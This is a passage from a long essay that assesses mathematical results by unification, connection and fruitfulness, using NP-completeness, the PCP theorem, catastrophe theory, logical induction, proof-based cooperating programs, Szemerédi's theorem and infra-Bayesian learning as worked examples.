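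The theorem does not supply a learning method that anyone could run, because no program can implement the oracle exactly. A program can approximate it with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but nothing indicates when they have settled. All players must also share the same oracle, and its random answers to ties can decide which equilibrium they reach. The theorem therefore leaves part of the problem of how players coordinate to the oracle.

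*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) restates the result in the language of game theory. It proves that when the players know which game they are repeating, ordinary Bayesian players with these priors converge in the sense of Kalai and Lehrer. This answers the 1993 question more directly than the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown environments. The 2025 paper also applies the theory to agents that predict their own actions instead of planning ahead.

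By this marker, the work has a much better record than most results in agent foundations. Economists outside the field posed the question 23 years earlier, and serious attempts by capable people had ended in impossibility theorems. But nobody had fixed in advance what "reasonably large" meant, or whether strategies that no computer can carry out would be acceptable. A game theorist who wanted to explain how people or firms learn could fairly say that the result answers a different question. The problem also did not reach the solvers entirely from outside. Hutter had put it on a 2009 list of open problems in his own theory of universal artificial intelligence, and he supervised Leike's doctorate.

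The solution to the grain of truth problem partly meets Hallett's criterion. The inventors of reflective oracles wanted agents that could reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, and they presented the oracles from the start as a foundation for game theory. The grain of truth problem is close to that purpose, so solving it with reflective oracles is less surprising than the link between modularity and Fermat's Last Theorem.

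Game theorists seem to have taken little notice of this work. Leike and his colleagues published it in the proceedings of an AI conference, an outside review of MIRI's papers that year left it out, and most of those who have built on it study AI or the theory of computation. Part of the reason may be that many game theorists had lost interest in the question. After the impossibility theorems, many turned to simpler rules that require no prior over the opponent's strategies, such as shifting towards actions that would have done better in the past.

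## Unifying separate results and linking distant fields

A result can also matter because it changes how other results relate. Mathematicians praise both unifications and connections for this, often in the same words. A unification brings separate results under one theory, while a connection links two fields that keep their own questions and specialists. The modularity theorem, which Wiles partly proved, is a connection, since number theorists still study elliptic curves and modular forms as different objects.

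### Which links matter

Two fields are easy to connect if the connection doesn't have to help answer any questions. For instance, one can encode any network as a whole number by giving each possible link its own prime and multiplying the primes of the links the network contains. Every theorem about networks then becomes a theorem about whole numbers, but this doesn't help anyone answer a question about networks that they couldn't answer before.

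Cheng and McLarty propose that a link matters if it lets people transfer problems, methods or results from one field to another, or if it reveals for the first time that two structures have the same form, regardless of how many fields are involved. They think one can often recognize such a link by later theorems, citations across fields, or the testimony of people who were there. They also warn that what counts as two fields depends on how people have divided up the subject, and that a taste for links may lead mathematicians to undervalue a breakthrough within a single field.

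A conjecture also gains value when it has links to many questions that were already important, according to the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whom DeDeo cites. DeDeo compares this to how people, in science and everyday life, value and sometimes overvalue explanations that tie together very different observations. A claim to unify is therefore likely to appeal to people before they have checked it. Most people also have to take such claims on trust, as DeDeo does with the importance of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that link number theory to other parts of mathematics.

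Mathematicians often describe the best links between fields as surprising, but surprise depends on what people expected. A link that astonishes an outsider may be familiar to specialists, and one that astonished specialists forty years ago may now be standard coursework. Surprise is good evidence of significance when many people knew both fields well and had reason to think they were unrelated. In a field with a dozen members, there may be nobody who had formed an expectation.

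### One definition for hundreds of problems

By the late 1960s, researchers in scheduling, logic, circuit design and network theory had each found problems that computers could solve only by trying nearly every possibility. In 1971 Stephen Cook found what many of these problems had in common.

Cook studied NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One such question is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, far too many to try, but checking one choice takes a single pass through the formula.

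A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B then also gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A, apart from the time the translation takes. Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. His proof writes out a run of the program that checks the evidence as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. True-or-false variables record what each cell holds at each step. A formula can then state that the first row contains the question, that each row follows from the one above, and that the program accepts at the end. Some choice of values for the variables makes this formula true exactly when there is evidence that the program would accept. Because the program is quick, the table and the formula are small.

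The following year Richard Karp used reductions to show that 21 well-known problems are all as hard as satisfiability. One of them, the clique problem, asks whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. The reduction from satisfiability takes a formula written as k clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. It creates a point for every condition in every clause, and links two points if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other. The formula "(x or y) and (not-x or z)" gives four points, with links joining x to z, y to not-x, and y to z. There is no link between x and not-x because they contradict each other. Each linked pair shows a way to satisfy both clauses. In general, the network contains k points that are all linked to one another exactly when the formula can be true.

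A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Reductions can be chained, so a problem in NP is NP-complete if a known NP-complete problem reduces to it. Michael Garey and David Johnson listed more than 300 such problems in their 1979 book *Computers and Intractability*. A fast method for any of them would give fast methods for all the others. Leonid Levin had independently reached much the same idea of NP-completeness in the Soviet Union.

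NP-completeness is among the clearest examples of unification. Hundreds of problems for which people had separately failed to find a fast method turned out to pose the same open question, whether every problem in NP has one. Someone proved that each problem on the list belongs there. Most of the credit goes to the definition and the first reductions. Nobody learned much about computation in general from the three-hundredth reduction, though it may have saved people in some particular field from years of looking for a fast method.

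The definition also doesn't cover approximate answers. Choosing the most valuable load for a bag with a weight limit is one of Karp's problems, yet computers can quickly find a load within 1 per cent of the best. Nobody knew how to quickly find a clique close in size to the largest. The two problems are equivalent when solved exactly, but in the 1970s nobody had a general way to explain why one was so much easier to approximate.

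### From cryptography to approximate answers

The explanation came from research on cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff wanted to know how someone could convince another person of a fact without revealing anything else. In 1985 they described interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker picks its questions partly at random, so a prover making a false claim will almost certainly give a wrong answer somewhere. A 1988 version has two provers who cannot confer, like suspects questioned in separate rooms. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that with two provers, a checker can quickly verify claims whose ordinary proofs would be too long to read.

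In 1991 Uriel Feige, Goldwasser, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra and Mario Szegedy adapted these methods to problems in NP. They showed that one can write the evidence for a "yes" in a special form, which a checker can test by reading a few places at random. They then turned the checker into a network:

1. For every random choice the checker might make, and every set of answers that would satisfy it, draw a point.
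2. Link two points if the same written evidence could produce both, which means that they never disagree about what is written in any place.
3. Two different points that share a random choice always disagree somewhere, so a set of points that are all linked contains at most one for each random choice. The largest such set therefore shows how often the best possible evidence would pass the test.
4. If the claim is true, some evidence passes every time, so the largest set has as many points as there are random choices. If the claim is false, any evidence fails at least half the time, so the largest set is at most half that size.

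A fast way to estimate the size of the largest clique to within a factor smaller than two would therefore distinguish true claims from false ones, and so give a fast method for every problem in NP. The 1991 network was slightly too large for this conclusion, so the paper was titled *Approximating Clique Is Almost NP-Complete*. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Safra, and then Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy, proved the result without the "almost". Their result, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), is that one can rewrite the evidence for any claim in NP so that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of places, however long the evidence is.

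Limits on approximation followed for many other problems, and Johan Håstad found one of the most precise. If every clause in a formula offers three alternatives about different variables, setting each variable to "true" or "false" by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee a larger fixed fraction of the best possible result unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

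This link easily passes Cheng and McLarty's test, and it satisfies Venkatesh's condition because people had wanted since the early 1970s to know what can be approximated. It was also very surprising, because many experts had worked on approximation and hardly any had a reason to look for help in cryptography. The 1991 team included people from both sides, among them Goldwasser, who had helped invent interactive proofs, and Lovász, a leading expert on networks.

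Methods also moved in the other direction. In 2005 Irit Dinur found a new proof of the PCP theorem. It starts from a network of constraints in which every attempted solution violates at least a tiny fraction, and it increases that fraction step by step. The proof relies on the structure of networks and uses much less algebra than the original. Designers of proof checkers and of approximation methods still work on different problems, but each group can now use the other's tools.

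### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory was expected to unify far more than NP-completeness did, and is much harder to judge. The French mathematician René Thom set it out in a 1972 book on how forms arise and change. It describes systems that settle into a state, like a ball at the bottom of a valley, while outside conditions slowly reshape the landscape. Usually the ball shifts a little as the valley moves, but if the valley disappears, the ball suddenly rolls into another one.

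For example, suppose the height of the landscape at position x is x⁴/4 − 3x²/2 + bx, where b is a condition that changes slowly. Valleys and peaks occur where the slope, x³ − 3x + b, is zero. If b is between −2 and 2, there are two valleys. As b rises to 2, a ball in the right-hand valley moves gradually to x = 1, and then the valley vanishes and the ball drops to x = −2. The ball returns to the right-hand valley only when b falls to −2, when it jumps from x = −1 to x = 2. If the number 3 also varies, the landscape depends on two conditions, and mathematicians call the resulting picture the cusp.

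Thom's classification theorem says that if a smooth landscape depends on at most four conditions, then, exceptional cases aside, valleys can appear and disappear in only seven basic ways, one of which is the cusp. Other mathematicians completed the proof. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, then used the cusp to model many things outside mathematics, including stock market crashes, prison riots, and a dog that is both angry and afraid and may suddenly switch from attack to flight. Some journalists compared catastrophe theory to the invention of calculus.

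In *Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory*, published in *Nature* in October 1977, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued that the theory's supporters had greatly exaggerated what it could do, and that it had achieved almost nothing in biology and the social sciences. The main difficulty was that the theorem applies only to a system governed by a smooth landscape of the right kind, and nobody had shown that an angry dog or a stock market is such a system. Quantities such as rage also had no natural scale. Because the theorem allows the axes to be smoothly stretched and bent, a cusp can be made to fit almost any data that contain a jump.

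Supporters replied that the critics had concentrated on the weakest applications. In optics, light's travel time along each possible path is the kind of function the theorem requires, and the physicist Michael Berry used the theorem to explain the shapes of caustics, such as the bright lines on the bottom of a swimming pool. Zeeman defended his models as testable hypotheses. Thom saw the theory more as a language for describing changes of form than as a way to predict quantities. Some economists later argued that their colleagues had gone too far in dropping the theory altogether.

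The replies were good where somebody could write down the function, and Zahler and Sussmann were largely right about the rest. Adding a problem to Karp's list requires proving a reduction, but Zeeman could add a prison riot to his because its graph looked right. The same seven forms do have a well-founded place in pure mathematics. Vladimir Arnold showed that they belong to a longer list that matches a known classification of symmetry groups, a connection that neither Thom's theorem nor the theory of those groups had led anyone to expect. So a theory can fail to unify what its supporters claimed and still provide a good connection elsewhere.

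### Logical induction

The best candidate for a unification in agent foundations is logical induction. In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics. Later philosophers and logicians suggested properties that a better theory should have. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collected 17 of them. For example, statements to which the method assigns a probability of 30 per cent should turn out to be true about 30 per cent of the time. The probabilities of two contradictory statements should not add up to more than 1, even before anyone can settle either statement. The method should also set its present probabilities on the assumption that its future ones will be more accurate.

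Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 0.4 must buy and sell shares at 40 cents. Each day, a theorem-prover publishes more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders place orders. A trader is any rule that computes its orders for day n in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

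Many statements will remain unsettled for a long time, and some forever, so a trader's holdings need a value in the meantime. The holdings get one value for each way of marking statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far, under the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all such markings, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

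If a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who buys one share every day will make 50 cents a day forever once the theorem-prover proves the statement, and risks only what it spent before then. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Once the theorem-prover has published "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every marking consistent with the published theorems, so the shares are worth at least $10.

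Other properties follow in the same way. If the price of a statement never settled, and kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 50. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never hold more than one share, so its profits would grow without limit while its risk stayed small. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices must settle. Similarly, if about one in ten digits of pi is a 7, and the inductor kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling them. The prices of these statements must therefore end up near 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better.

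It is not obvious that any reasoner can meet this condition. One problem case is the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". It is true and worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, and worthless otherwise. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must make no trade at some price in between. The reflective oracle avoids a similar paradox by answering at random at the threshold.

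The construction lists all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. The weights are small enough that the combined trader can never lose more than $2. Each day, the reasoner chooses prices at which the combined trader can make almost no money. If any single trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

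Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to meet only two of the 17 requirements, that a computer can carry it out and that no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that ten more follow. They took this as evidence that their condition captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had earlier supported ordinary probability in the same way, by showing that its laws follow from the requirement that no bookmaker can guarantee you a loss.

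This is a proper unification by the standard that catastrophe theory failed, because each of the ten properties has a proof. The properties were also mostly other people's ideas, some decades old, so the list was not tailored to the method. But their earlier proponents had often described them only informally, so Garrabrant and colleagues had to choose exact versions, whereas the clique problem was already precise when Karp reduced satisfiability to it. A philosopher might reasonably say that being well calibrated only in the long run is not what anyone meant by calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their method meets some of the requirements.

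The theory's main weakness is that most of its guarantees describe only what happens eventually, and for some of them nobody can calculate how long that takes. If a function gave the day by which every provable statement would have a price above, say, 99 cents, a computer could use it to determine which statements are provable, and no computer can do that in general. The method is also too slow to be practical, and one cannot direct it to think about a particular question. It therefore fails two of the five remaining requirements, those about efficiency and choosing what to think about. It cannot meet a third, that seeing every instance of a general law should eventually make one certain of the law, because this is incompatible with requirements that it does meet. Whether it meets the other two is unclear. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is not for practical use, and compare it to Ray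 Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which shares its basic idea with many practical methods in statistics.

Logical induction also connects distant fields. It uses betting to combine Solomonoff's idea of pooling the advice of many simple rules with the logician Haim Gaifman's way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Proofs that would otherwise be about logic instead describe a profitable trade. This is a transfer of method in Cheng and McLarty's sense, though mostly from the theory of learning and betting into logic. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for some transfer in the other direction, for example that economists would use logical inductors in place of the perfect reasoners in their models.

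### Programs that cooperate by proof

Agent foundations also links game theory to provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The link concerns a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma played by computer programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

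In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied the same idea, and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Two exact copies cooperate, but adding a harmless comment to one makes both defect. A program that runs its opponent to see what it will do isn't much use either, because two such programs will simulate each other forever.

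Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. FairBot can't be exploited as long as the formal system in which it looks for proofs never proves anything false. But it isn't clear what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

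Löb's theorem settles the question. Martin Löb published it in 1955 to solve a problem posed by the logician Leon Henkin. By the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. A system that could prove the harmless-looking statement "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it is true. The proof goes as follows.

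1. Assume that the system proves "if p is provable, then p". Using a technique of Gödel's, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then p".
2. Suppose that S is provable. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then p", and it can also prove that S is provable. Putting these together, it can prove p. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then p is provable".
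3. Combining this with the assumption gives "if S is provable, then p". But that is just S, so the system has proved S.
4. Since it has proved S, it can prove that S is provable. By step 3, it can therefore prove p.

Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If p is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so p will be true. The system can prove this by examining FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove p. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove, because by the same argument, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect would defect against itself.

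The two FairBots don't have to be copies, and may even be written in different programming languages. FairBot's one obvious fault is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 points when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

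Barasz and colleagues used more of provability logic than Löb's theorem. They defined a class of "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' choices. A theorem of provability logic says that certain self-referential formulas always have exactly one solution, up to equivalence. It follows that any two modal agents have a definite outcome against each other, which a computer can calculate. Two members of the group wrote a program that checked the results. Barasz and colleagues also proved that no modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator without checking what its opponent would do against some third program. This result would have been difficult even to state without provability logic.

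Methods therefore clearly moved from logic to game theory, but there is less evidence that methods moved the other way. Barasz and colleagues proved their theorems about agents that can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. They said that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known among logicians, and that interested readers could build the corresponding programs. Critch found that there was still something to prove for a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k characters. A proof that something has a short proof may itself be too long for the program to find, so each step of Löb's argument has to fit within the limit.

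Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) that depends on k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k beyond some threshold. In a well-designed proof system, f only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k. Two FairBots therefore cooperate if their limits are large enough, and so do many pairs of different programs that follow a similar fairness rule. The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold.

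A game thus led to a new theorem in logic, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. This is some evidence of movement in the other direction, because that journal's referees judge papers as logic. But it is only one theorem, and a MIRI researcher proved it for use in the game. It would be stronger evidence if logicians with no interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma had used the theorem to prove something else.

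Critch also gives evidence that the result is surprising. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and every one of them, like Critch himself, got it wrong at first or gave a bad argument for the right answer. The survey was informal, and people also get unimportant puzzles wrong. It shows that most people don't think of Löb's theorem when they hear the question. Once somebody points out the theorem, the proof for unlimited FairBots takes two lines. Critch's respondents had only just heard of FairBot, whereas the link between interactive proofs and approximation surprised people who had worked on approximation for years.

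The link does satisfy Venkatesh's condition, since people outside agent foundations cared about both subjects it connects. Löb's theorem is a standard part of logic, and economists had begun to study contracts that refer to one another. In 2012 Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes published a paper in *Econometrica* about players whose strategies are logical formulas that can mention each other. But Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial. People and companies can't hand over reliable copies of their source code, and even the limited programs might need impossibly long calculations.

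Programs can also cooperate robustly without provability logic. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. Because each program in the chain may stop and cooperate, the simulation eventually ends, and two such programs always cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other. So Löb's theorem isn't essential to the conclusion about games, though it provided the first convincing example. By contrast, every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses modularity.

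The proof-based version is still used. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem in an appendix to derive the equilibrium between two FairBots. It adds nothing to provability logic, so here too ideas pass only from logic to the study of agents.

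## Opening new questions

A result is fruitful when it leads to further work, as Gödel's first incompleteness theorem led to Löb's theorem, which explains why two FairBots cooperate. In 1931 Gödel constructed a sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof. He used it to show that any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some statements undecided. Henkin later asked whether a sentence that is true exactly when it does have a proof can be proved. Löb's answer generalized Gödel's second theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

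Cheng judges the fruitfulness of Gödel's work by the new proofs and generalizations that followed, and by what people learned about where it no longer applies. For instance, a system with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement it can express. People also asked whether undecidable statements ever come up in ordinary mathematics, since Gödel had constructed his to be undecidable. In 1977, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found one that concerns only finite sets of whole numbers.

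### Which questions count

Counting a theorem's consequences doesn't measure its fruitfulness, because every theorem has infinitely many. From any statement A, for example, one can deduce "A and A". In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden argues that a fruitful concept needs significant consequences, and that one way a consequence can be significant is by helping to explain something people already want explained.

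His main example is a law about remainders. Given two odd primes p and q, one can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as p when divided by q, and then ask the same question with p and q swapped. Gauss proved that the two answers agree unless p and q both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite. For 5 and 11, both answers are yes, because 1² leaves the same remainder as 11 when divided by 5, and 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. For 3 and 7, the answers differ. 1² leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 3, but no square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, because the only possible remainders are 0, 1, 2 and 4.

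Dividing by p seems to have nothing to do with dividing by q, and the textbook proofs show that the law holds without really explaining why. Gauss found eight proofs, and mathematicians have since found more than two hundred. Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced a symbol that equals 1 if the answer to the question about p and q is yes, −1 if it is no, and 0 if q divides p. The whole law then becomes one equation, in which the product of the two symbols is (−1) raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1)/4. The symbol looks like a bookkeeping trick, since it only moves the separate cases into its definition, but Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used it to cut the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two.

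Gauss also wanted a law for fourth powers, and to find it he had to extend the whole numbers to include the square root of −1. Others looked for laws about cubes and higher powers in other extended number systems. In the 1920s Emil Artin found a general law that covers all of these, and Legendre's symbol is a special case of the symbol in Artin's law. Tappenden concludes that Legendre's symbol was a natural concept all along, but that only the later mathematics could show this. He notes that mathematicians can always generalize a theorem, but that most generalizations are completely uninteresting.

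A result can therefore raise many questions without being fruitful. People must be able to make progress on the questions, someone other than the author must want to try, and the answers must be useful beyond the original puzzle. Hardy's fact about 8712 met the first two conditions, but the answers have been useful only for problems about reversing the digits of numbers. *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness* (2018) likewise treats fruitfulness as the capacity to develop a research programme, which one can assess by its questions and its methods for attacking them.

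Cheng and McLarty warn that judgements of fruitfulness depend on whom one asks, since a number theorist will find Wiles's proof fruitful but a financial mathematician may not. Nobody has said how many applications a proof needs to count as fruitful. They also think the criterion favours prominent fields over equally important niche ones, which makes sense because prominent fields have more people to take up a question. They add that a simple proof can still be enormously fruitful.

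### From acquaintances to prime numbers

Frank Ramsey, who also gave the betting argument for probability, proved a theorem of this kind for a paper on formal logic published in 1930. Its smallest case is that among any six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If Ann is one of the six, then at least three of the other five know her or at least three don't. If three know her, either two of them know each other and form a group of three acquaintances with Ann, or all three are strangers to one another. If three don't know her, the same argument works with the roles of acquaintances and strangers swapped. However large a group of mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers you want, every big enough gathering contains one. Tao regards this as the discovery of a new kind of theorem, one that shows complete disorder is impossible. The undecided statement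 that Paris and Harrington found is a slightly stronger version of Ramsey's theorem.

Bartel van der Waerden had already proved a similar theorem about numbers. If you colour every whole number red or blue, one colour contains arithmetic progressions of every length. The numbers from 1 to 9 are enough to force a progression of three, 1 to 35 a progression of four, and 1 to 178 a progression of five. Van der Waerden's proof gave upper limits far too large to be useful estimates. Erdős and Turán wanted better ones, and also hoped to find long progressions among the primes. In 1936 they made a conjecture about sets containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers, which later became Szemerédi's theorem. It would explain van der Waerden's theorem, because when finitely many colours cover all the numbers, at least one colour must cover a positive proportion of them.

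The early results were mostly counterexamples. Felix Behrend constructed surprisingly dense sets with no three-term progression, which ruled out the most ambitious versions of the conjecture and many simple ways of proving it. In 1953 Klaus Roth proved the conjecture for three-term progressions. If a set is spread out as evenly as a random one, it contains about as many progressions as a random set would. Otherwise, it is noticeably denser along some long progression. Roth then kept only the part of the set in that progression, renumbered the progression's terms 1, 2, 3 and so on, and repeated the argument. The density rises each time and can't exceed 1, so the process must eventually produce a three-term progression.

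Roth and others tried for years to extend this to longer progressions. Szemerédi proved the case of length four in 1969 and all lengths in 1975. His intricate 1975 proof included a lemma about large networks that others have used ever since. But the proof relied on van der Waerden's theorem, so it gave no better estimates, and Erdős and Turán's original question about quantities was still open.

Furstenberg's 1977 proof translated the problem into dynamics. It represents the set as an endless row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each number in the set, and treats each step along the row as one tick of a clock. A progression then corresponds to a state that returns to the same region after d ticks, 2d ticks, 3d ticks and so on. Furstenberg showed that if the motion preserves volume and the region has positive volume, some states must return in this way. He and his colleagues used the method to prove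 many related theorems, some of which had no other known proof for decades. The method also raised a question in dynamics, whether certain averages converge over time, which Bernard Host and Bryna Kra answered almost thirty years later.

Imre Ruzsa and Szemerédi found that Roth's theorem follows from a fact about triangles in networks. Longer progressions needed the corresponding fact about hypergraphs. It was not proved until the 2000s, and it gave another proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Timothy Gowers found that Roth's method had stalled because its test for whether a set looks random misses a kind of order that matters for progressions of four or more terms. He replaced the test and obtained much better estimates for both Szemerédi's theorem and van der Waerden's.

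Szemerédi's theorem had four proofs, but nobody could deal with the primes. The theorem doesn't apply to them because the proportion of numbers that are prime falls towards zero, and is already only about one in 23 near ten billion. Green and Tao showed that the theorem also holds inside a very thin set, for any subset that takes up a positive proportion of it, as long as the thin set looks random enough. They then used Goldston and Yıldırım's work to find a suitable set containing the primes. Their proof drew on Host and Kra's constructions, ideas about hypergraphs, and Tao's incomplete but useful attempt to rework Furstenberg's argument for finite sets.

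This history supports Tao's claim that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce other kinds. Ramsey discovered a phenomenon, Erdős and Turán had the taste to ask the right question about it, Szemerédi supplied technique, and Furstenberg found an analogy that grew into a theory. This may have happened because each proof left a definite gap for someone with different skills to fill. Szemerédi's proof gave poor estimates, Furstenberg's gave none at first, and none of the four proofs worked for the primes.

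Tao concludes that the value of a piece of mathematics depends partly on the larger story it belongs to. He admits that this story is hard to predict, though mathematicians sometimes sense that a piece of work is "on to something". In 1950 Erdős and Turán's conjecture was 14 years old and had produced little except counterexamples. They also made a stronger conjecture, about sets of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity, which was still open when Tao wrote in 2007. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved it for three-term arithmetic progressions in 2020.

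### Busy fields that stand still

Tao also describes five ways an active field can stagnate, though he calls them hypothetical and somewhat exaggerated. Each would be hard to notice from inside the field, because the people in it would have real achievements to point to.

A field can drift when its researchers keep generalizing and refining results for their own sake. Each paper improves on the last, so every author can show progress, and only someone who asks what the improvements are for will notice the drift. Another field might be full of astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving. Its conferences would be exciting, and anyone who judged it by the number of questions it raised would call it very fruitful.

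A third field solves unrelated problems with whatever trick works. It would have an excellent record of solved problems, and its members might not notice that their work lacked a common theme. A field can also become too theoretical, so that people keep recasting old results in more technical frameworks without any breakthrough. They would feel they understood more each year, since more would follow from fewer principles, but a newcomer might spend years learning the framework only to find that it proves what people already knew. In a field that reveres its classical results, people may keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of them. They would have high standards and a good idea of who was meeting them, but they would prove no new theorems.

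Several of these fields would score well on one of the usual markers, such as solved problems, unification or new questions. Tao thinks the main protection is contact with other fields, along with respect for different ideas of what good mathematics is. A small field whose members mostly read each other's work has less of both. But Tao thinks a new field should put more weight on conjectures, experiments and loose analogies than a mature one, so a young field with many conjectures and few theorems is not necessarily stagnating.

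### Learning when every hypothesis is false

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme is a good test of fruitfulness in agent foundations, because it began with the question of how an agent should learn when the true world is not among its hypotheses, and has since produced theorems. Kosoy wants to build a mathematical theory of agents from learning theory, which studies how quickly a learner can improve with experience.

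Bayesian reasoning can go badly wrong in this situation. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time or that it does so 30 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 per cent hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by around 100, which gives odds of roughly 10³⁷ to 1. The agent will therefore be practically certain of one of the two false hypotheses, and later tosses may make it just as certain of the other.

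Leike and his colleagues avoided the problem by making the set of hypotheses large enough to contain the truth, which took an oracle that no computer can implement. Kosoy and Alexander Appel assume that the set cannot contain the truth, because the physical world is far too complex for an agent inside it to have an exact description among its hypotheses (Appel and Kosoy, 2025, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*). In 2020 they published a series of online posts about an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is always between 40 and 60 per cent, and may change in any way from toss to toss. This can be true of a coin whose behaviour nobody could describe in full. A self-driving car might have good probabilities for how vehicles move, but only limits on what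 an individual driver will do. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set and picks the action with the best worst case.

Sets of distributions and worst-case choice are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers who design robust controllers have studied them for decades. One difficulty is how to learn from an observation without abandoning a sensible plan. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. You win $1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so, and you win $1 if you then guess correctly whether it is red or black.

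Before the draw, planning to guess black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, since 60 balls are black or yellow. Planning to guess red guarantees only 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. If you then learn that the ball isn't yellow and update each distribution separately in the usual way, red still has at least a 1/3 chance, but black might have none, because all 60 balls may be yellow. So you switch to red and abandon the better plan.

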